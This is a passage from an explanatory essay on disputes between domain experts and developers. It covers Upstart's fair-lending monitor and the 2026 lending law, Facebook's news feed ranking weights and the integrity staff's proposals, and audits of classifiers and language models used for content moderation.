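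A minimum standard of the kind Guerdan and colleagues recommend for targets could have helped here too. In 2020 the parties could have set the largest acceptable fall in partners' expected profit and named someone to make the estimate. Based on the monitor's figures, Model 2 would have failed with a limit of 2% but passed with a limit of 5%. The parties might not have agreed on a number, but they would have argued about the trade-off itself before either side knew which models the limit would rule out.

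Upstart also suggested a special purpose credit programme, which American law allows lenders to set up for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Upstart's programme would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified partly by neighbourhood, and each partner bank could have chosen whether to join. The monitor and the two groups declined to work on it or endorse it, and gave no view on its merits.

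When the work ended in March 2024, Upstart (2024) published a joint statement with the two groups. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of government affairs, said the company's own measures would "achieve the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's. The monitor had not verified this claim. Ashok Chandran of the Legal Defense Fund said the outcome showed that regulators needed to give more guidance.

### The law in late 2026

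However, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has since taken the position that the Act does not cover disparate impact. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which also covers special purpose credit programmes, was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never taken this position before. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

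Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The CFPB also restricted the kind of programme that Upstart had offered as a compromise. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) that the rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

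Two lawsuits challenge the changes, and both involve organisations from the Upstart case. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington on 27 May, together with BLDS, the consultancy that had supplied the monitor's statistician (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the Legal Defense Fund is helping to represent the plaintiffs in a second case, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments there continue until 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the question is likely to reach the Supreme Court, and the justices may well agree with the agency.

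Home loans are different because they fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed repealing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the standards to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Even without those regulations, lenders would remain liable under court precedent (Nixon Peabody, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, 2026). A lender could therefore have to consider less discriminatory alternatives for a loan to repair a roof, but not for a personal loan to repair a car.

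The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using such a system. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

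Older EU law still applies during the delay. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 requires member states to prohibit practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless those practices are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A specialist could argue that a model is not "necessary" if a fairer one would achieve the same aim. But neither the directive nor the AI Act gives a figure for how much accuracy a lender must sacrifice. Under the AI Act, most developers of credit models will also check their own compliance.

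In the United States, the new rule has weakened the position of fair-lending specialists. In 2020 the two groups could offer Upstart a promise not to sue over its approval rates, but for personal loans that promise is now worth much less. A company in Upstart's position would still have a strong legal reason to check whether its inputs were standing in for race, since that can count as intentional discrimination. It would have much less reason to look for a fairer model, and even less to accept one that cost its investors money.

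## What Facebook's news feed should reward

Facebook's staff and executives disagreed about what the news feed should reward, whereas Upstart and its monitor agreed on what the credit model should predict. In January 2018 Facebook began to rank its news feed by a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Members of its integrity teams, whose job was to limit harms such as misinformation and hostility, soon warned that the score favoured angry posts. Executives accepted some of the changes these staff proposed, narrowed others and refused several.

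Both sides worked for Facebook, and many of the integrity staff were data scientists or engineers, so the line between domain experts and developers is less clear than in a hospital. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to the American authorities in 2021.

### How the score works

A ranked feed starts with a few hundred posts that a user could see. For each post, a trained model predicts the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Twitter later published a formula of this kind, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social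 Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs Facebook's version from public statements and leaked documents. Slightly simplified, it is:

score = closeness × [w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …]

The model learns the probabilities (P) from users' past behaviour, but people at Facebook choose the weights (w). Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives those for the first half of 2018:

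| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had about five words or more. Facebook then adjusted for how close the two people were, multiplying the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report nearly the same point values but give 30 for an RSVP.

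Suppose a user could see either a friend's photo of a new puppy or an argument about immigration in a group she belongs to. The probabilities here are invented, and friends' interactions count in full.

| | Points | Puppy | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10% | 12% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2% | 10% |
| Total | | 1.40 | 3.85 |
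| Closeness | | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 1.40 | 1.93 |

She is six times as likely to like the puppy as the argument, but the argument ranks first because it will probably draw more comments. If every emoji on the argument were "angry" and Facebook gave those no points, it would still score 1.63 and stay first. Among strangers it would score only 1.16, and the puppy would rank first.

### Why Facebook chose these weights

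In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri, the head of the news feed, announced that Facebook would favour posts from friends and family, and posts that started conversations, over videos and other material from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

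According to the internal documents, the company also had a business reason. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen during 2017, and it feared people might eventually leave. Staff built the first version of the score in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what led them to post more. Many of the users surveyed placed little value on having their posts reshared.

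By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the fall in comments and generally increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, so it switched to a mixture of MSI and recommended videos there. By September it had done the same in 11 countries.

### What the integrity staff found

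Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about self-care and animals struggled to reach people. An internal researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

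In April 2019 two researchers passed on complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Other staff found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's data scientists also found that "angry" reactions were much more frequent on false or toxic posts.

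Very high scores could also defeat Facebook's existing safeguards. When a model judged a post harmful, the system might cut its score by half. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that some scored as much as a billion, which was enough to reach the top of anyone's feed even after being halved.

These documents are good evidence of what the staff measured and believed, but reporters sometimes claimed more than that. Hagey and Horwitz's headline says that Facebook "got angrier", but much of the evidence they quote is complaints from publishers and political parties, who had their own reasons to dislike the change. They also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with clashes about Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise.

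Merrill and Oremus write that the formula "fostered rage". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. The figures in the documents support this, with 11 billion "love" reactions a week against 429 million "angry" ones. But these totals cover the whole site, and the staff were worried about politics and health, where angry reactions were concentrated.

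### What happened to their proposals

The staff wanted to change the score in several ways, and most of their proposals had mixed fortunes:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reduce the influence of hyperactive users ("Sparing Sharing") | Accepted at a fifth of the proposed strength |
| Build a classifier for highly polarised posts | Refused |
| Give the "angry" reaction less weight than other emojis | Refused in 2019, accepted in 2020 |
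| Stop boosting posts that people are likely to reshare | Accepted for politics and health, and in a few countries |
| Demote posts that users would call "bad for the world" | Accepted in a weaker form |

The first proposal, Sparing Sharing, was meant to reduce the influence of the most active users. A user who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on the rankings than one who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts were also much more partisan than average. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, report that Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared heavily to sell cookies. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. Their account relies on unnamed sources, and Kaplan said he did not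 remember the Girl Scout example, though he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers.

The reshare proposal concerned "downstream MSI", the part of a post's score that came from the comments and shares it was likely to attract as people passed it on. Early tests showed that reducing it for posts about politics and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending the change to all posts. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

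The staff eventually had more success with the emojis. Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points in 2020, after further research showed that users disliked receiving angry ones. It then set "angry" to zero. An internal proposal from July shows that the team asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. After the change, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active on Facebook.

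Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of a comment much higher. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that this could have helped divisive posts, since starting an argument is an easy way to get comments, but no published document confirms that it did.

### Facebook's defence

Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, replied to Horwitz and Seetharaman in *Investments to Fight Polarization*. He said they had picked out "a couple of isolated initiatives" and ignored dozens of others, including fact-checking and limits on which groups Facebook recommended. He said some of these had cost the company revenue.

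In October 2021 Facebook sent its staff a longer defence, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It repeated that the 2018 change was based on research on well-being, and conceded that people might now see more posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It also argued that one company's ranking formula could not explain divisions across a whole society, because American polarisation began rising decades before social media and polarisation had fallen in several countries where people use social media heavily.

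That is a good answer to anyone who calls Facebook the main cause of polarisation, but it doesn't answer the integrity staff, most of whose findings were narrower. A formula can give a Polish party a reason to attack its opponents more often even if most of Poland's divisions have other causes.

Facebook had a stronger case when it worried about side effects. During the 2020 election it limited the spread of live videos that its systems linked to the vote, and it admits that this also affected ordinary posts unrelated to the election. Kaplan called some of the staff's ideas for making conversations more civil "paternalistic". Because the American far right had more accounts and publishers than the far left, even a rule against clickbait affected conservatives more. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the company's review process, thought it reasonable to worry that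 engineers might let their own politics influence the feed.

But the review process introduced another kind of politics. In *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a December 2020 memo, a departing Facebook employee wrote that the public policy team often blocked changes that could harm powerful politicians. That July, for example, the company vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations because it feared being accused of bias during the election. A colleague replied that Facebook was already interfering too much with what people could say.

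### Judging a change by the metric it challenges

The dispute involved all four kinds of disagreement. The question of fact was whether the new score led parties to post more attacks, and the question of measurement was whether a long comment indicates a meaningful conversation. The question of values was how much activity to give up for a calmer feed. There was never much doubt about who had the right to decide. A major integrity change needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments, and if they disagreed, Zuckerberg decided.

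Under his condition, a fall in MSI would count against the staff's reshare proposal, even though they were arguing that MSI was a poor measure of what it was meant to measure. Suppose a change would remove 100,000 comments a day, of which 60,000 are insults. The staff would regard most of that as an improvement, but the test would count all 100,000 as a loss.

The same measure appears in Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal notice of a month-long trial in countries at risk of violence. The team tested three changes: slowing posts that were spreading fast, demoting posts at least two reshares from the original, and removing downstream MSI from all posts. It planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, but also "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" (sessions are visits to Facebook).

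The employee who wrote the memo on political influence had also described how the yardstick could undo a change after launch. Part of the ranking formula looked like this:

value = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

Upstream activity is what the person who sees the post is expected to do, and downstream activity is what others are expected to do if that person passes it on. An ordinary demotion lowers γ₁ for a post that a model has flagged as harmful. The integrity staff wanted to lower γ₂ for every post. The employee believed that Facebook still judged experiments by upstream and downstream activity together. If that was true, and a lower γ₂ pushed down some popular kind of clickbait, an engineer could find another signal that brought it back. Total activity would then rise, and the engineer could launch the change as a success.

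The same employee thought that lowering γ₂ was the wrong remedy anyway. If the goal was

engagement − β × harmful content

then it would be more efficient to demote harmful posts directly than to penalise everything people were likely to share. (β says how much engagement the company would give up to get rid of a given amount of harm, which is a value judgement.) This is a strong argument where models can recognise harmful posts. The team behind the experiment wanted changes that ignored content precisely because its models missed a lot in the countries concerned.

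Facebook told the Senate in 2021 that its evaluation of employees "does not turn on any single goal or metric" (Facebook, 2021). That can be true even if a fall in one metric was enough to stop a launch. Executives also had reasons to watch engagement. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently keep using a platform substantially longer than people with chronological ones. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee noted that use "immediately drops" wherever Facebook turns ranking off. But the employee also thought that ranking had made online friendships shallower.

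Even with a different metric, Facebook's tests would have missed some harms. Facebook tested changes by giving them to some users and comparing those users with the rest. As the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, this method cannot detect a harm that reaches everyone. For example, if political parties post more attacks because of the ranking, users in both groups see them.

### Experiments on other feeds

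Outside researchers have since tested parts of the staff's case, mostly on Twitter, now called X. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without being told which set it came from.

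Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24) than tweets in the chronological feed. Users liked the engagement ranking's tweets very slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. For politics at least, people's reactions were a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

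Asking people what they want has its own problems. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each user had said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. A variant that chose the less hostile of equally popular tweets had far fewer attacks and no extra tweets from the user's own side. Each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, so a real platform might find better options.

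In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of some of their 1,256 participants for a week before the 2024 American election. The extension did not delete any posts. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and counted any post with at least four of them as polarising. Moving these posts down the feed made participants 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made participants 2.5 degrees colder. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports shifts of about two degrees each way in the version that *Science* published in 2025.

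Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, which suggests that a calmer feed need not reduce engagement much. However, participants reposted 0.46% of what they saw when hostile posts were moved down, against 0.74% in the control group. A difference that large could be due to chance in a study of this size, but if it were real, it would matter a lot to a company like Facebook that counts reshares. The researchers also found that polarising posts got no more engagement than other political posts, which is some evidence against the idea that hostility increases engagement.

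In the longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers held a competition for alternative rankings and tried them on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. The new rankings used language models to find "prosocial" posts and show more of them. The researchers conclude that this can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement, which is roughly what the integrity staff had hoped for.

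Other results favour Facebook. Milli and colleagues note that in an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, replacing the ranked feed had no significant effect on polarisation within three months. None of these studies could test the Polish party's complaint, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people does not give parties and publishers a reason to write differently.

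### Meta's ranking since then

In August 2021, sixteen months after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. This was part of what her team had wanted, but it covered only some subjects.

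Facebook did not publish the weights in its news feed formula, and few of the leaked documents date from after 2020. In October 2021 it said that the "angry" reaction still had a weight of zero. Outsiders do not know how much of the 2018 formula is still in use.

One check on false posts in Facebook's feed has since weakened. Facebook used to rank posts lower when independent fact-checkers rated them false. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace the fact-checkers with notes written by users, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Immoderate Proposal* (2025). Kaplan, Meta's new chief global affairs officer, said that the community would now decide when a post needed more context.

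## Writing the rules that moderation models apply

Policy specialists usually write the rules that determine whether a post stays up on a site, but software now applies many of those rules. In the older method, raters label thousands of posts according to the policy, and developers use the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories. In the newer method, the site gives a language model the written policy each time the model judges a post. Policy specialists can then change a rule themselves by editing the document, but recent tests suggest that this gives them much less control over the model's decisions than over the wording of the rules.

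### One comment, two methods

Suppose a site's policy says, "Remove slurs. People may generally use them about their own group." A gay man comments on photos of the local Pride march, "You queers are the best thing about this town." The policy writer would leave the comment up because she considers "queer" a reclaimed slur, an insult that the people it targets have adopted for themselves.

Under the older method, the comment might fare like this:

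1. A project manager shortens the policy into instructions for raters. The instructions include a few examples, but none with a reclaimed slur.
2. Raters read similar comments without seeing the photos or the authors' profiles. Six out of ten call them violations, so the recorded label is "violation".
3. Developers train a classifier on these labels and thousands of others. It learns to give high scores to comments containing "queers".
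4. The man's comment scores 0.8. The site's engineers have set the threshold at 0.7, so the site removes it.

Under the newer method:

1. An engineer turns the policy into a prompt, the written instructions for a language model. "Generally" seems too vague, so the engineer writes, "Allow a slur only if the author belongs to the group."
2. The model receives the prompt and the comment but no information about the author. It treats "you queers" as a sign that he is an outsider and returns "violation", with a sensible-sounding explanation.
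3. The site removes the comment.

The policy writer's meaning can get lost at several points in either method:

| | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Who rewrites the policy | Whoever instructs the raters | Whoever writes the prompt |
| What applies it to a new post | A classifier trained on the raters' labels | A language model, usually from another company |
| How the site changes a rule | New labels and retraining | An edit to the prompt |
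| Who decides what follows from a verdict | The site | The site |

### Perspective API

The best-known product of the older method is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". It is free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day from users including *The New York Times*.

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The raters' instructions, which Rieder and Skop (2021) quote in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, instead described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the public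 definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while the instructions required only one. "What a damn stupid law" is rude but would drive few people away, so raters could label it toxic without it meeting the published definition.

At least ten crowd workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. Jigsaw also built a second set of models from 16 million comments that the *Times* had moderated since 2007. Professional moderators had tagged each rejected comment with a reason, so these labels came from domain experts. But the moderators had chosen the tags for their daily work, long before anyone planned to train a model on them. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments had the tag "inflammatory", and that the staff would probably have used finer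 distinctions if they had known about this later use. Other news sites then used the resulting "likely to reject" score, which reflected one newspaper's idea of a good discussion.

Websites chose their own thresholds and what to do with the scores. *El País* warned commenters before they posted, while other sites used the scores to help moderators sort comments. But the scores were easy to misread. They estimated how likely a reader was to find a comment toxic, so a high score did not mean severe abuse. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw also scaled them to a test set in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that set. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, Bayes' rule gives

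odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

which is a chance of about 11%. A site that deleted everything above 0.7 could have deleted far more harmless comments than it expected.

Such mistakes put some groups at more risk than others. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. The developers again decided whose problem to fix when they drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as harmless examples. This worked well for the listed terms, but Rieder and Skop note that the list covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability and left out social class.

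Later studies, which Hartmann and colleagues review, found that Perspective also flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. In one study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document the rating process well enough for outsiders to tell whether the problem with dialect came from the choice of raters, their instructions or the comments they saw. The choice of raters can matter. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Some researchers have responded with jury-style models, which predict each rater's vote separately so that a site can choose whose votes count.

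The meaning of a score could also change without a website's operators deciding anything. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time and did not let users stay on an old version. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A site that kept its threshold at 0.7 would have become more lenient without its operators knowing.

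Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw published much more about its model than its competitors did, which made its failures easier to find. Perspective also did better than academic hate speech models in realistic tests, though none did well.

The dispute over Perspective's labels was partly about whether a single comment without context is good evidence of toxicity, and partly about whose sense of rudeness should count. Jigsaw answered some of the criticism, but the dispute is now ending because Jigsaw is closing the service for business reasons. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will stop after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not help users move to another system. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers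 can still study it, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the rating guidelines.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that use the newer method and that anyone can download and modify. A customer supplies a policy and a post, and the model decides whether the post breaks the policy and gives its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site could write one about fake reviews. OpenAI contrasts these models with older classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples.

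With this method, a customer's own policy staff can test a new rule in an afternoon, and a site that downloads the model can keep using the same version, which Perspective did not allow. But OpenAI trained an internal version of the system by rewarding it when it matched human experts' judgments about how a policy applied, and the public models use the same approach. Customers who write their own policies therefore probably still depend on other people's ideas of how to interpret a policy.

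OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Such classifiers are cheaper to run, and OpenAI uses small ones to select the content that its slower reasoning system should examine.

Policy writers have to adapt their rules to the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools, recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria, and examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but early tests suggest that 400 to 600 work best. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. In the Pride example, the engineer avoided such words but did not send ambiguous cases to a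 person. A rule that sent the comment to a moderator whenever the author's identity was unclear would have been closer to what the policy writer wanted.

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) argue in *Policy-as-Prompt* that this way of working merges two jobs. Policy writers have to learn how phrasing affects a model, and engineers who refine prompts end up making policy, often without any training in it. Palla and colleagues expect companies to need "AI policy translators" who understand both jobs. They also worry that experts will start to favour simple rules because models handle them well, even when a more flexible rule would suit the site better.

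Researchers tested how much phrasing matters with 2,115 playlist requests that moderators at a large music platform had labelled. GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests using several versions of the same policy. A version with headings and bullet points was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter sentences, were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but they gave different verdicts on some requests. A site that compared only average accuracy would treat these two versions as interchangeable, although some users would get a different decision depending on which one it used.

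This makes it hard to assign responsibility for a mistake. The policy writer may have chosen the wrong words, the engineer may have changed their effect while reformatting them, or the model may have misapplied a clear rule. Under the older method, individual raters' mistakes could partly cancel out across a large set of labels, whereas a badly worded prompt affects every post.

### How closely models follow the policy

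If the newer method returned control to policy experts, a clearer definition would lead to better decisions. Chance and Chang (2026) tested this with reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose*. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang compared the majority label with the classifications from Perspective and eight language-model systems, four of them general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, and four built for moderation.

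No system agreed reliably with the community. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system could have been right that often by calling every post reclaimed. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to their prompts. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, and Perspective was among the weakest systems.

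Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" brought the verdicts of four systems closer to the community's but made those of two others worse. The remaining two, WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, could not be adjusted this way. The explanations changed more than the verdicts. Without the definitions, the models gave different reasons for different slurs, such as affection or community membership. With them, the models mostly repeated words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and used the vocabulary of reclamation even to explain why a post was derogatory. A policy writer who checked only the explanations could easily conclude that the models were applying her definitions well.

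The researchers also added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts and 6 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient but no better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests it may have improved a little, but the change also makes it more likely to miss real abuse.

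This audit has two limitations. The systems were not the newest, and better models may follow definitions more closely. The community members also had to suppose that each author belonged to the group, but a site often doesn't know who the author is, and no wording of the policy can supply that information.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models change their verdicts when the rule changes. They gave four models the same texts under three separate rules, which prohibited strongly offensive language, harmful intent, and practical help with doing harm. The question "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the rule against harmful intent but not the rule against practical help, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 classified it as breaking both.

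The usual accuracy scores can hide this. Suppose one text breaks both rules, another breaks only the second, and another only the third. A model that always answers "violation" is right about two of the three texts under each rule, but it gets both verdicts right for only one text. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at texts for which the second and third rules required different verdicts, and counted how often a model got both right:

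| Model | News comments | Sensitive posts on X | OpenAI's moderation test | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

Random guessing would get both verdicts right 25% of the time. The models were better at separating offensive language from harmful intent. GPT-5.2 got between 41% and 78% of these pairs right, so the written rule does affect the models' verdicts.

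Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and a formula turned the scores into the labels this study treated as correct. For example, a text broke the rule on intent if it scored above 3 for both a harmful theme and approval, and its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by more than 2. Five people checked 200 texts, including many of the difficult ones, and their majority view matched the labels for 82% to 98% of the texts, depending on the rule. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most. Zhang and colleagues add that clearer prompts might help.

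A model and human raters can apply the same definition differently. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared labels from language models with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Given the raters' question and definitions, Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% of the comments toxic, while a majority of raters called 7.6% toxic. Much of the difference involved the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

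All seven language models in the study had this bias, and a stricter threshold did not remove it. When each model flagged only as many comments as the raters did, it was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with four or more such words as one with none. Nothing in the definition mentions "you", so a policy writer could not have found the problem by rereading her policy. The words before the slur might already have made the model more likely to flag the gay man's comment at the Pride march.

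The bias also distorted a broader finding. People write "you" more often when they reply to each other, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth in a thread, while the human labels showed it falling slightly. Overall agreement with the raters was a poor predictor of this error. When asked for a score from 0 to 100, Haiku agreed with the raters better than Google's Gemma 3 did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but Haiku got the trend wrong while Gemma got it right.

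So the newer method gives policy experts real control only if they can also check the verdicts. Checking still takes human labels, though fewer than training a classifier does. Yue and Vance found that about 1,000 well-chosen labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a library of difficult cases, such as satire and local references, and logging every change to the prompt with the reason for it. They are unsure which small edits deserve a formal record. A site could decide by testing every edit and every new model on the library, and requiring the policy team's approval when a verdict changes. Otherwise an engineer who tidies the prompt's punctuation can change how the policy is applied without anyone noticing.

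### ORES, where volunteers supplied the labels

Wikipedia used the older method for years but gave far more of the work to people who knew the field. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015) reports that Wikipedia editors labelled past edits to train ORES, a service that scored edits to articles. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, describe how volunteers could also request a new classifier and help design it. By then there were 110 classifiers for 44 languages.

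Halfaker, who led the project at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Geiger wanted to give engineers less control over moderation. English Wikipedia received about 142,000 edits a day, which went live without review, and volunteer programmers had built tools to remove vandalism quickly. Moderation with these tools was brusque toward newcomers, and many left. ORES therefore had separate labels for "damaging" and "good faith", so if a newcomer broke a table by accident, a tool could undo the edit and send a friendly explanation.

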